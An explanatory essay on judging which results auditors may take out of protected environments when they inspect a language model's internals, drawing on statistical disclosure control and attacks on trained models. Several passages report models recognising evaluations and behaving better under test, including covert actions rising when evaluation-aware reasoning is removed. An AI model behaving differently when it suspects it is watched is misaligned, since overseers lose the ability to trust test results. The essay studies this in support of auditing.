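# What counts as a disclosive output when auditors inspect model internals

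## What auditors take away from a model, and what must stay behind

An AI audit is an examination of a model by an organisation independent of its developer. Most outside auditors send the model text and read its replies, much as customers do. Some also want to examine the computation that produces the replies, which requires running their software next to the model. Developers guard their models closely, so the usual proposal is to run the auditor's software beside the model in a protected environment, a computing setting that only approved results can leave.

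Someone then has to approve the results. A disclosive output is a released result from which someone could learn protected information, either from the result alone or by combining it with other information they can obtain. Statistical agencies let researchers analyse confidential records on similar terms, and trained staff check the results for disclosive outputs before release. This practice is known as output checking. But the results of a model audit are very different from a table of incomes, and judging them requires some knowledge of what happens inside a language model.

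### The parts of a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Software cuts the input into tokens and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer draws on the vectors of the earlier tokens and adds a correction to the current one. If *h*ₗ is a token's vector after layer *l*, the next layer computes, in simplified form,

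*h*ₗ₊₁ = *h*ₗ + *f*(*h*ₗ, *W*ₗ).

The *W*s are the weights, the learned numbers that define the network. They stay the same for every input, and anyone who has all of them and the architecture (how the layers fit together) can run the model. The *h*s are activations, which the network computes at every layer for every token, so they depend on both the weights and the text.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation *h* by another weight matrix *U* to get *z* = *Uh*. The entries of *z* are the logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities for the next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and activations 4,096 numbers long, *U* holds about 205 million weights.

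During training, the developer measures how badly the model predicted a stretch of text and calculates how that error would change if each weight moved slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient, and the developer repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. An auditor can compute gradients without training the model, for example to find out which words of a prompt a reply was most sensitive to.

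### Four things an auditor might ask to release

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. The developer has loaded the model into a protected environment. The auditor brings 200 transcripts of obvious tests and 200 of ordinary use, runs the model on all of them, and asks the developer to release what the analysis produced.

An auditor might request the activations themselves. For the five tokens of "Is this a test?" at layer 20, these form a table of five rows and 4,096 columns. If the transcripts average a thousand tokens, the activations for the whole set come to about 1.6 billion numbers at that layer.

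An attribution map is much smaller. It is a set of scores for how much each input element or internal component contributed to an output. If the model refused a request, for example, the word "benchmark" in the prompt might score 0.6 and "please" 0.02.

The auditor could also train a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from activations. Here it would compute *w*·*h* + *b* and label a transcript a test if the result was above zero. The probe weights, *w* and *b*, are 4,097 numbers that the auditor fitted, and they are not part of the model's own weights. A mean-difference vector is a simpler alternative. It is the average activation over the 200 tests minus the average over the 200 ordinary transcripts. An auditor can use it to detect the behaviour, or add it to the activations during a run to steer the model.

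An extracted feature is a direction in a model's activations, found without using labels, together with an interpretation of it. An auditor can find such directions with a sparse autoencoder, for example, which is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The auditor may find one direction among thousands that is active mainly on exam questions. An extracted feature commonly comes with a short label and the passages of text on which it was most active.

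### What the developer has to protect

The obvious secret is the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines model theft as acquiring a functional copy of a model, whether by taking the weights directly or by training an imitation on the model's outputs. The paper, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, distinguishes this from capability reconstruction, in which an adversary learns enough about training methods, data pipelines and alignment techniques to build something similar. Capability reconstruction doesn't require the weights, so architecture and training know-how are secrets too. These secrets can include quite dull facts. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats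 the hidden dimension, 4,096 in the example above, as sensitive intellectual property.

Training data raises separate concerns because much of it belongs to other people. It can contain personal details, licensed text, or documents that the developer or a client wants to keep secret. EleutherAI, a research group that has worked on outside evaluation of non-public models, also lists user privacy as a risk, which matters if an auditor wants to analyse real conversations.

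A single release can be harmless for one kind of secret and disclosive for another. If the passages attached to the exam-question feature come from the training corpus, publishing them reveals training text word for word but gives a thief almost no information about the weights. Raw activations on the auditor's own prompts involve no text that needs protecting from the auditor, but each vector is the exact result of applying secret weights to a known input, and enough such pairs begin to determine the weights. A mean-difference vector has as many entries as the model is wide, so even one discloses the hidden dimension.

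Whether an output is disclosive depends on what the recipient already has. A model's width, for example, is not a secret if the developer has published it. A recipient who has the model's weights, or the similar weights of an open model from which it was lightly revised, can test a guess about the input text by running it through them and comparing the activations with the released ones. Without the weights, the recipient needs another method. It also matters who the recipient is, because the auditor's own staff are bound by contract, while the readers of a public report include the developer's competitors.

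### Why auditors want internals at all

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that, among other things, an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs may mistake what caused what. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, sharpened the argument in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), a policy post written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The post starts from the problem that models can often tell a test from real use (evaluation awareness) and may behave better in the test.

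A model sometimes writes this suspicion into its chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering, but often it does not. Anthropic found verbalised evaluation awareness in its model Mythos Preview at a rate of 0.8%. It estimated the unverbalised kind at 6.5%, using probes built from contrasting sets of prompts and a tool that translates activations into words. If the probes were right, an auditor who could read only the chain of thought would have missed most of the awareness, but nobody has an independent record of what a model silently recognised to check them against. The steering experiments are firmer evidence that the internal signal is tied to behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the internal vectors related to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and the earlier Opus 4.6, some forms of misbehaviour increased.

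Apollo Research also cites its own work with OpenAI on the model o3. Removing evaluation-aware reasoning from the chain of thought raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary customers cannot do, but it did not require access to activations. It is better evidence for deeper access in general than for access to internals.

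The post asks that evaluators get intermediate activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect evaluation awareness, and that companies that steer their models in internal tests offer outsiders an equivalent. For security, it suggests protected and isolated environments and leaves the technical details to the research community. Those details matter for the figures the post relies on. Few developers would hesitate to release a single number such as the 6.5% rate, but anyone who wants to check it, or to run the same test on next year's version of the model, needs the probe.

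Charnock and colleagues sort the possible arrangements into three access levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator queries the model and reads its outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information. It adds logits, some activations and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further) on the evaluator's own data.
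- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information: full activations, gradients and logits, and fine-tuning towards any objective the evaluator chooses.

They wrote the scheme to define the "appropriate" access that the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for but doesn't specify. In practice, evaluators usually get access near the bottom of the scale. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) reported that outside assessments were mostly limited to black-box access. Charnock and colleagues found much the same ten months later, and some evaluators had less than a week before a release.

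They also put the greatest security risk at the top of the scale, since activations and gradients can help an evaluator recover internal parameters or even weights. Their main remedy is to let evaluators work through an interface or on the developer's premises, so the parameters never leave the developer's servers. This prevents anyone from copying the weight file, but it does less to limit what a recipient could infer from results that do leave.

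### What left the enclave in August 2026

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot that put a proprietary model and outsiders' test material in the same sealed machine. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the pilot was meant to prevent benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen the test questions. AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private prompts. AVERI took its prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before.

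The machine was a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory and issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks the fingerprint before sending anything in. The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads prompts and evaluation code. Each side then reviews the other's code, though the owner may redact parts of it. Once both approve, the enclave runs the computation and releases the result to whichever party they agreed on beforehand.

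The general design gives the evaluator only aggregate metrics, but the AVERI run released more. AVERI encrypted and decrypted the prompts and the model's outputs, and its own staff graded the outputs, so AVERI could read the model's answers. OpenMined, the non-profit whose software coordinated the exchange, adds in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google DeepMind could see neither prompts nor responses and that neither evaluator could see the weights. Trask and colleagues say that the prompts in the Singapore run concerned harmful content in Singapore's context, but they do not describe the grading.

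They report no release of activations, gradients or other internals, and they list activation probing and steering among the evaluations for which many evaluators require the weights. The pilot was a black-box evaluation under unusually strong secrecy. Its forerunners had similar aims. In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried the method on GPT-2, an old public model, with five rows of a biology dataset. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that runs safety benchmarks in the same type of hardware.

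Trask and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the pilot. Some of Google's code was proprietary and was not inspected, which AVERI knew and accepted, and Google's own services signed the enclave's fingerprint. Both weaknesses mainly affect the secrecy of the prompts. To protect the weights, Google could read an evaluator's program before it ran. The published procedure has no later step in which a person looks at the result.

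That may be enough for graded answers, but it would be a weak safeguard for internals, because the same code can produce a safe or a disclosive result depending on the data. For example, a program might average the activations of every transcript that matches a filter. The code is the same whether the filter matches 200 transcripts or one, but if it matches only one, the "average" is that transcript's own activations, and an enclave would still output them unaltered.

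### Grades for access, none for results

The RUSI paper makes the most detailed attempt among these works to rate how dangerous each kind of access is. Hurel and colleagues, with support from Google, drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts to produce an Access–Risk Matrix, which grades each combination of access type and harm type as low, medium or high. A high grade means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and that an attack would be significantly harder without it.

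The authors rate read access to model internals as high risk for model theft and accidental exposure, and medium risk for capability reconstruction. They rate querying the model, which includes access to its logits, as medium risk for theft, and access to training data as high risk for capability reconstruction. These ratings, which they call "indicative rather than conclusive", are a reasonable guide to whom a developer should let in and with what precautions.

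The matrix's categories are too coarse for deciding what may leave. Activations, weights and architecture share one row, so the 1.6 billion activations in the earlier example, a single mean-difference vector and a complete copy of the weights all get the same high grade. Hurel and colleagues list "no-export environments" among the technical controls against theft. Read literally, that would keep the auditor's findings inside along with the weights. Under any looser reading, someone must decide whether each requested result is safe, and the matrix has no rule for this.

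## How statistical agencies decide that a result is disclosive

Statistical agencies must decide whether a result is disclosive every time a researcher asks to take one out of a secure data facility. The confidential data there are records, typically one row for each person or company, and the results are tables, averages or fitted models. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) sets out rules for judging such results, mainly for British research facilities. *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) covers the tables that Europe's national statistical institutes publish themselves.

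### Minimum counts

The threshold rule requires every released figure to be based on a minimum number of records. The checker releases a figure based on *N* records only when *N* ≥ *T*, where *T* is the threshold.

The average wage of a town's mining engineers is safe to publish only if it covers at least three engineers, assuming they don't share what they know. If the town has one engineer, the average is that engineer's wage. If it has two, most readers learn neither wage, but each engineer can double the average and subtract their own wage to get the other's. With three, an engineer who does a similar calculation learns only the combined wages of the other two.

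If an agency thinks that three companies might pool their figures, perhaps because they use the same financial adviser, it needs a threshold of five, so that at least two companies remain outside the pool. But agencies rarely know how large a pool to expect. Hundepool and colleagues imagine a cell with 100 companies, 99 of which are listed on the stock market and publish their accounts. Anyone could subtract the 99 published figures from the total to find the last company's figure, but preventing this would require a threshold of 101, which would be absurd. They conclude that a threshold above three normally makes little sense.

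Most research facilities use a threshold of five or ten. Ten has been popular since at least 2003, when the research laboratory of the UK's Office for National Statistics adopted it in place of three (Ritchie, *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, 2022). The laboratory's staff had run simulations, now lost, in which the danger from comparing overlapping tables became negligible once the threshold passed five. Ten left some margin, and researchers were willing to accept it. Other facilities followed, though thresholds in the UK's public sector facilities still range from 3 to 30. Ritchie wrote that "ten is popular because it is popular" and found no statistical argument for any particular number above three.

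The SACRO guide, a year later, does contain an argument for a threshold above three, though not for one as high as ten. Suppose three people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5, and a researcher reports a mean of 4.33 and a standard deviation of 0.58. The answers must add up to 13, so they are either 5, 5 and 3 or 5, 4 and 4, and only the second set has that standard deviation. Summary statistics for a small sample with few possible values can reveal the individual answers in this way if the researcher reports enough decimal places. The problem shrinks quickly as the number of records or possible values grows.

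The units counted must also be independent. A cell with five people may contain a single family, and four doctors' surgeries may all belong to one organisation. Ritchie advises checkers to treat such a group as one observation.

### Subtracting one result from another

Two results can each meet the threshold and still expose somebody when a reader compares them. In the SACRO guide's example of this, known as differencing, the mean earnings of the 16 people in a village are £49,125. The researcher drops the highest earner as an outlier and reports a mean of £32,400 for the other 15. The reader can calculate

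16 × £49,125 − 15 × £32,400 = £786,000 − £486,000 = £300,000,

which is what the missing person earned. Both means satisfy a threshold of ten.

Counts can also reveal information about one person when two tables are compared. In Ritchie's example, one table shows 12 rural residents aged 50 to 54 and another shows 11 rural homeowners of that age, so exactly one of the residents does not own a home. The facility would need a threshold of 35 to prevent any differences of one or two between those tables. A percentage can reveal this kind of information within a single table, since "92% white" in a group of 12 means that one person is not white.

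No checker can prove that a table is safe from differencing, because they would have to know about every other table that anyone has made or will make from the same data. It is unclear how often differencing happens in practice. Ritchie argues that the risk in research facilities lies mainly within a single project, since separate researchers select and clean the data differently and seldom produce tables that differ by exactly one person. A higher threshold reduces the remaining risk because two large groups are less likely to differ by exactly one record, though such a difference reveals just as much when it occurs.

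Subtraction also complicates the obvious remedy for a small count, which is to leave the cell blank. This table of former students comes from the SACRO guide:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 212 | 104 | 316 |
| College | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Vocational school | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Total | 251 | 116 | 367 |

With a threshold of ten, the agency must suppress the 8 and the 4. But a reader can subtract 21 from 29 to recover the 8. If the agency wants to keep the totals, it must also suppress the 21 and the 18, which are harmless in themselves. This step is called secondary suppression. A reader can still work out from the remaining figures that the two hidden counts for women add up to 12, so the number of college women is between 0 and 12. Hundepool and colleagues call such a range the feasibility interval. When a dominance rule applies, the agency must make the interval wide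 enough that nobody can estimate a protected contribution too closely.

The same problem arises between linked tables, which share cells or totals. Ritchie concluded from this that a higher threshold doesn't always lower the risk. In the example, one table splits 40 residents aged 60 to 64 into 26 urban and 14 rural. Another splits the same 40 people into 4 with a degree and 36 without. Under a threshold of five, the facility hides the 4 and reduces that table's total to 36, so that nobody can recover the 4 from that table alone. But the first table still shows a total of 40, and subtracting 36 from it reveals the 4.

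A threshold of three would have avoided the problem because the facility would have published the 4 as harmless. A threshold of 15 would also have avoided it by hiding the 14 rural residents and removing the 40 from the first table. Only the threshold in between leads the facility to hide a number and then reveal it. Whether this counts as harm depends on the facility's aim, because revealing a 4 does no harm if the facility is concerned only about counts of one or two. Ritchie modelled both aims on simulated and real data. More records reduced the risk, but a higher threshold could raise or lower it, and clearer guidance on what to produce sometimes helped more than changing the threshold.

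Secondary suppression across both tables would have protected the 4. Statistical institutes can do this because they plan their tables in advance and have software, such as τ-ARGUS, that searches for the least damaging set of cells to hide. Ritchie doesn't generally recommend secondary suppression for research, where nobody knows which tables will come next and researchers resent losing harmless figures.

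### Totals that one contributor dominates

A figure may be calculated from many records and still depend mostly on one of them. If a Premiership footballer lives in a small village, someone could use the village's average earnings to roughly estimate the footballer's. Dominance rules limit how much of a total may come from its largest contributors. They mostly protect businesses, whose competitors know the market well and would find even an approximate figure useful.

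Let *X* be the total and *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on the contributions, from the largest down. Under the (*n*, *k*) rule, the total is unsafe if the *n* largest contributions exceed *k* per cent of it:

*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ > (*k*/100)·*X*.

Under the *p*% rule, the total is unsafe if too little remains after removing the two largest contributions:

*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100)·*x*₁.

If three companies, A, B and C, have turnovers of 48, 48 and 4 million, their total of 100 million passes an (*n*, *k*) rule with *n* = 1 and *k* = 50, because no company accounts for more than half. The total fails the *p*% rule at *p* = 10, because the 4 million left after removing A and B is less than 10% of A's turnover, which is 4.8 million. The *p*% rule is better here because B can subtract its own 48 million from the published total and conclude that A's turnover is at most 52 million, an estimate only 4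 million too high.

Any rule that considers only the largest contributor's share of a total ignores what the second-largest contributor knows. Hundepool and colleagues show this problem with a rule that limits the largest share to 90%. If the two largest contributions to a total of 100,000 are 50,000 and 49,000, the total passes the rule, but the second company can subtract its own contribution and estimate the largest to within 2%.

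An (*n*, *k*) rule with *n* = 2 does take the second company into account but tends to block too much. To match *p* = 10, an agency would set *k* at 100 × 100/(100 + *p*), or about 90.9. Suppose A contributes 52,000 and B 50,000 to a total of 110,000. B's best estimate for A is 60,000, more than 15% too high, so the total passes the *p*% rule. But A and B together make up 92.7% of the total, so the (2, 90.9) rule would block it. Hundepool and colleagues recommend the *p*% rule because it compares the error in B's estimate with A's figure, which is what needs protecting.

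They also insist that agencies keep the value of *p* secret. In the same example, if B knows that *p* is 10 and sees that the agency has published the total, B can infer that the smaller companies together contribute at least a tenth as much as A. A's figure is then at most 60,000/1.1, or about 54,500, which is within 5% of the true value.

Both dominance rules make sense only for contributions that cannot be negative. If contributions can be positive or negative, large ones can cancel out, so the total no longer limits the size of any of them. Hundepool and colleagues suggest loosening the rule in that case, or even replacing it with a minimum count.

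In research facilities, dominance checks rarely block anything. Ritchie tells checkers not to spend much time on them unless the group is small and well defined, its largest members are easy to identify, and each of those is as large as all the others together. A checker usually can't see dominance in a finished table, so the researcher has to calculate the ratios from the records.

### Models with too many coefficients

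For fitted models, checkers replace the threshold with residual degrees of freedom, the number of records minus the number of fitted coefficients. A regression of wages on age and education has one coefficient for each explanatory variable and one for the intercept. With *N* records and *K* coefficients, the usual requirement is

*N* − *K* ≥ 10.

Suppose a researcher fits 12 coefficients to the wages of 12 workers. The model can normally reproduce every wage exactly, so anyone who has the coefficients and knows a worker's age, education and other characteristics can calculate that worker's wage. With 22 workers, 12 coefficients are normally too few to match every wage. The predictions miss most of the wages, and the coefficients do not reveal by how much. Requiring ten more workers than coefficients is a convention, like the threshold of ten, and became widespread after a set of European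 guidelines in 2010.

A regression can also give a reader the same information as a table of averages. This happens when all the explanatory variables are categories and the model includes every combination of them, which statisticians call a saturated model. For example, a wage regression with two categories for sex and two for ethnicity has four coefficients, from which a reader can work out the average wage of each of the four groups. If one group has a single member, the reader learns that person's wage, even when thousands of other records keep the degrees of freedom high. Checkers assess a saturated model as a table of averages, but it is easy to miss. When one appeared in the exam for an output-checking course, the vast majority of candidates failed to notice it.

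### Facts about everyone in a group

If all the students in a survey have taken cannabis, anyone who sees that result and knows that a particular student took part learns that the student has taken cannabis. This is class disclosure, and no minimum group size prevents it, because the same result for a larger group exposes more people.

Class disclosure often comes from empty cells in a table. A table in the SACRO guide divides people by education and income. Of the 20 who left school without qualifications, 8 are in the lowest quarter of earners, 12 in the next quarter and none in the upper half. From the two empty cells, a reader can infer that every unqualified person in the data earns less than the median.

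Other zeros reveal nothing. In data from 2002, no 16-year-olds earn less than the minimum wage, because it didn't apply to them then. Ritchie calls this a structural zero, one that follows from the definitions. An evidential zero is a cell that could contain someone but that everyone would expect to be empty, such as 16-year-olds with a university degree. A count of one in that cell would reveal far more than a zero, because newspapers have probably written about that person.

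A checker therefore has to ask whether the shared fact is already known and whether outsiders could tell who belongs to the group. Software can find the zeros, but deciding which of them matter takes some knowledge of the world, because the table contains neither answer.

### Safe and unsafe statistics

Applying every rule to every result would be slow, so checkers first identify the type of statistic. They must assess each instance of an unsafe statistic because it carries a meaningful risk of disclosure. A safe statistic carries no meaningful risk in any genuine use, whatever the data, because its mathematical form hides the individual records.

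A statistic counts as unsafe until someone shows that it is safe. *Towards a comprehensive theory and practice of output SDC* (Derrick, Green and colleagues, 2023) describes the test. An analyst asks whether low counts or extreme values make the statistic risky, whether recalculating it with one more record would expose that record, and whether it has any other reasonable risk of its own. The statistic is safe only if all three answers are no.

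Regression coefficients pass. In an ordinary linear regression they equal

(*A*ᵀ*A*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*y*,

where *y* lists the wages, or whatever the model predicts, and *A* is the table of explanatory variables. Every coefficient depends on every record. When there are more records than coefficients, infinitely many sets of wages would produce exactly the same coefficients, so nobody can work back from the coefficients alone to the wages. Ritchie argues that the same interdependence rules out differencing, since a new record changes the whole calculation.

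That argument depends on the reader not having *A*. If two regressions differed by one record, someone who had *A* and the unrounded coefficients for both could multiply each set of coefficients by *A*ᵀ*A* to recover *A*ᵀ*y*, then subtract one result from the other to obtain the extra person's wage. Ritchie replies that outsiders very rarely know this much about the people in a confidential dataset. Earlier guidance told researchers to withhold one coefficient as a precaution, but Ritchie no longer considers this necessary.

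Maxima and minima fail the test. In one of Ritchie's examples, men's hourly wages run from £7.60 to £59.93. The maximum probably belongs to one man, which breaks the threshold rule, and it also discloses that every man in the data earns £59.93 or less. The minimum is harmless because £7.60 was the legal minimum in the example. Rounding offers little protection, since an extreme value striking enough to identify someone will still be striking when rounded, so the usual remedy is to leave the value out.

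Safe statistics still get a brief check. For a regression, the checker confirms that the model has enough residual degrees of freedom and isn't saturated. Ritchie argues that little would go wrong if the checker forgot to do this, because a real researcher would have to do extremely bad statistics to fail.

### Fourteen statbarns

Researchers use too many kinds of statistic for anyone to write separate rules for each. The SACRO project therefore grouped them into "statbarns", short for "statistical barns", so that a checker can treat all the statistics in a group alike. Statistics in the same statbarn must have the same functional form, the same disclosure risk in principle, and the same possible remedies.

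Statistics that look different can share a form. Means and totals belong together because researchers nearly always report the sample size, so a reader can multiply the mean by it to get the total. A pie chart is a table of counts. Counts and totals go into separate statbarns because one large contributor can dominate a total, but each person adds exactly one to a count. Survival tables, which show how many patients remain in a study after each day, are also counts, but each row follows from the one before, so blanking out a cell hides little.

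The list in October 2023 was as follows. The last column gives the project's own view of how well anyone understood each group.

| Statbarn | Examples | Class | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | Tables of counts | Unsafe | Very well understood |
| Statistical hypothesis tests | *t* and *F* statistics | Safe | Provisional |
| Correlation coefficients | Regression coefficients | Safe | Confirmed |
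| Position | Median, quartiles | Unsafe | Provisional |
| End points | Maximum, minimum | Unsafe | Very well understood |
| Shape | Standard deviation, skewness | Safe | Provisional |
| Linear aggregations | Means, totals | Unsafe | Very well understood |
| Mode | Most common value | Safe | Provisional |
| Non-linear concentration ratios | Herfindahl index of market concentration | Safe | Provisional |
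| Calculated ratios | Odds ratios, risk ratios | Unsafe | Confirmed |
| Survival tables | Hazard and survival tables | Unsafe | Provisional |
| Gini coefficient | Gini coefficient of inequality | Safe | Provisional |
| Linked or multi-level tables | Nested categories | Undecided | Unknown |
| Clusters | Cluster analysis | Undecided | Unknown |

Checkers treat the two undecided groups as unsafe. Half of the groups are only provisional, and even "confirmed" means that the conclusion rests on just one or two papers. The project calls only counts, totals and extreme values very well understood, and these have been staples of official statistics for decades.

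The list was also changing quickly. The version that Derrick and colleagues presented in September 2023 also had fourteen statbarns, but it grouped maxima and minima with the median and gave smoothed distributions their own group. By October, the team had moved smoothed distributions in with the regression coefficients and separated maxima and minima from the median. A maximum reveals something about anyone known to be in the data, while a median does so only if the reader knows which half of the ranking that person is in.

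Green, Ritchie and White (2024) presented the scheme in a peer-reviewed conference paper, and it has been fairly stable since. In July 2025, *Quantitative Data*, an online guide for output checkers, still gave the number of statbarns as fourteen, and the team had fully described twelve of them. The other two appear to be linked tables and clusters. Some names had changed, with "coefficients of association" replacing "correlation coefficients" and "extreme values" replacing "end points".

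### What the rules take for granted

All of these rules protect individual records within a group. The threshold and degrees-of-freedom rules depend on the number of records, a dominance rule compares the largest record with the rest, and a differencing check tests whether two releases together could isolate a record. Adding records generally makes a result safer because each one has less influence on it. Class disclosure is an exception, but it too reveals something confidential about the people in the group.

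This description fits training documents and user conversations reasonably well, but not a model's weights, because they aren't one record among many. The same weights enter every activation the model computes, so the number of transcripts used to produce a result doesn't indicate how well the result conceals the weights.

The rules also assume that the researcher isn't trying to extract a record. Ritchie states that output checking does not consider "bad hat" actors, partly because a checker probably couldn't detect deliberate falsification. Other controls are meant to keep such people out. Output checking is one part of the Five Safes framework, which also covers the choice of projects, the vetting and training of people, the security of the setting and the level of detail in the data.

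"Safe" statistics depend heavily on this assumption. If a researcher with 1,000 wage records adds a variable that equals 1 for one worker and 0 for everyone else, the regression will fit that worker's wage exactly. Anyone who knows the worker's other characteristics can then calculate the wage from the coefficients. Yet with five coefficients, the model has 995 residual degrees of freedom and easily passes the check.

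Ritchie dismisses this kind of manipulation because a researcher in a secure facility can already see all the records and gains nothing by hiding one in a coefficient. The argument is weaker for remote job servers, where researchers submit code to run on data they can't see. Ritchie relies on those servers' operators, who record all the code and would notice a transformation with no legitimate purpose. An auditor who can run code on a model but can't read its weights is in much the same position as the remote researcher.

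## What happened when researchers asked to take trained models out of secure data facilities

Researchers increasingly use the confidential records in secure data facilities to train machine-learning models, and then ask to take the trained models out. Hospitals can't use a model, and other scientists can't check the work, unless the model can leave the facility. But checkers can't use the rules for tables and regressions to determine whether a model reveals any of the records it was trained on.

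### Why a checker can't read a trained model

In *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues found that the reason for treating regression coefficients as safe statistics does not extend to trained models. Each coefficient depends on every record, and so does each weight in a neural network. But a large statistical model might have a hundred coefficients, while a machine-learning model can have millions, usually in a binary file that nobody can read. With so many adjustable numbers, a model can also overfit, meaning it matches the training records very closely but predicts new ones poorly. An overfitted model is more likely to reveal the unusual people in its training data.

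Some model files contain actual training records, which anyone who opens the file can read. To predict whether a patient will survive, a nearest-neighbour model might find the five most similar patients in its training data and predict the outcome that most of them had. It needs the training records to do this, so its file includes all the training data. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two classes, and its file includes the training records that fix the boundary's position, known as the support vectors.

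Even an ordinary regression model can contain its training data, because the standard function for fitting many types of regression in the statistical language R stores that data in the model by default. A checker who rightly approves a printed list of coefficients could release every patient's record by approving the same regression as a saved file. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) suggests checking that the file is orders of magnitude smaller than the training data. This check is less useful for large neural networks, which can have more weights than training examples.

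What counts as disclosure is also less clear. The usual rules are based on whether a reader could work out a particular value, such as someone's wage. But an attacker might recover a blurred face from a model trained on photographs, and a relative might recognise it even if no pixel is exactly right. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort records into final groups called leaves. If everyone in a leaf had the same outcome, that is class disclosure, but a large tree can have many such leaves. Ritchie and colleagues say it is unresolved whether any one of them matters.

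They also take dishonest researchers more seriously than the guidance on tables does. A researcher gains little by hiding one wage in a regression, but a complete medical image or genome may be valuable, and a checker is unlikely to find one hidden among a model's millions of weights.

### Testing a model by attacking it

Even if nobody can read the model, the facility can measure what an outsider could learn from it. Two attacks matter most. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training data. This can be sensitive in itself, because if a model was trained only on cancer patients' records, anyone in the training data has had cancer. Attribute inference fills in a missing part of a record. In one of DARE UK's examples, an attacker knows from the news that a politician is 62, smokes, and has diabetes and asthma. The attacker queries a model trained at the local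 hospital and learns that the politician is probably overweight and has slightly raised blood pressure.

Membership inference works because models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on. A small error proves little by itself, since some records are easy to predict anyway. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, allows for this by training many stand-in models, called shadow models, to learn what errors to expect. If the real model's error on a record is *e*, the attacker estimates

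*p*(*e* | record in the training data) / *p*(*e* | record not in the training data).

A ratio far above 1 suggests that the record was in the training data.

*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, a free software package that helps facilities run such tests. It has two parts, one for use before training and one for use afterwards.

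The first part, SafeModel, wraps familiar training software and warns researchers about risky settings. The facility keeps its limits in a file that researchers can't edit. One limit is the minimum number of records in a leaf, which is 1 by default in the standard software, so a leaf can describe a single patient. SafeModel also detects when someone trains a model with a risky setting and then changes it to an acceptable value without retraining.

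The second part, Attacks, simulates attacks on the finished model. The package includes a worst-case membership test as well as LiRA, because a facility can't recall a model once it has left and someone may later invent a better attack. In the worst-case test, the simulated attacker gets information a real attacker would rarely have. It receives the model's outputs for records already labelled as training data or not, and uses them to train a second model to tell the two apart.

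For attribute inference, the simulated attacker has a complete record except for one value. The attacker tries every possible value and guesses the one that makes the model most confident, or makes no guess if no value stands out. The package then calculates

attribute risk ratio = share of training records guessed correctly / share of other records guessed correctly.

If the attacker recovered smoking status for 30% of the training patients and 20% of other patients, the ratio of the two rates would be 1.5. Smith and colleagues count only a ratio above 1 as a leak, because any useful model captures general patterns. If a model helps people guess smoking status equally well for patients inside and outside the training data, it reveals nothing specific to the training records. A guess at a numerical value counts as correct if it is within 10%, a margin borrowed from the limits that agencies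 use when they suppress cells in tables.

DARE UK warns facilities against relying on average success rates. Suppose an attacker does no better than chance on 990 patients but identifies the other ten with certainty. The average would look harmless, but a checker would not release a table just because most of its cells were safe. The tests also require records the model has never seen, so the facility has to withhold some from the researcher at the start of the project.

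### How well cheap checks predict an attack

LiRA typically requires 50 to 100 shadow models for every model under review, which takes a lot of computing. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, tested whether checks that need less computing could find the risky models first. Some of these checks are structural. They examine how a trained model divides up its training data, and they are translated directly from the rules for tables and regressions.

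| Statistical rule | Version for a trained model |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Every leaf holds at least *k* training records. In a model without leaves, at least *k* records must share each output. |
| Residual degrees of freedom | The training records outnumber the model's adjustable numbers by at least ten. |
| Class disclosure | For *N* training records, the model never gives any outcome a probability below *k*/*N*. |

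With 1,000 records and *k* = 10, the lowest permitted probability is 1%. A leaf of 12 patients who all died would pass the threshold check but fail the class disclosure check, because the model would predict a 0% chance of survival for similar patients.

The study covered single decision trees and two methods that combine many trees, random forests and XGBoost. Preen and Smith used six datasets, most of them medical, and tried about 73,600 combinations of dataset, method and settings. For each combination they split the data at random ten times, ran LiRA with 100 shadow models, and averaged the results.

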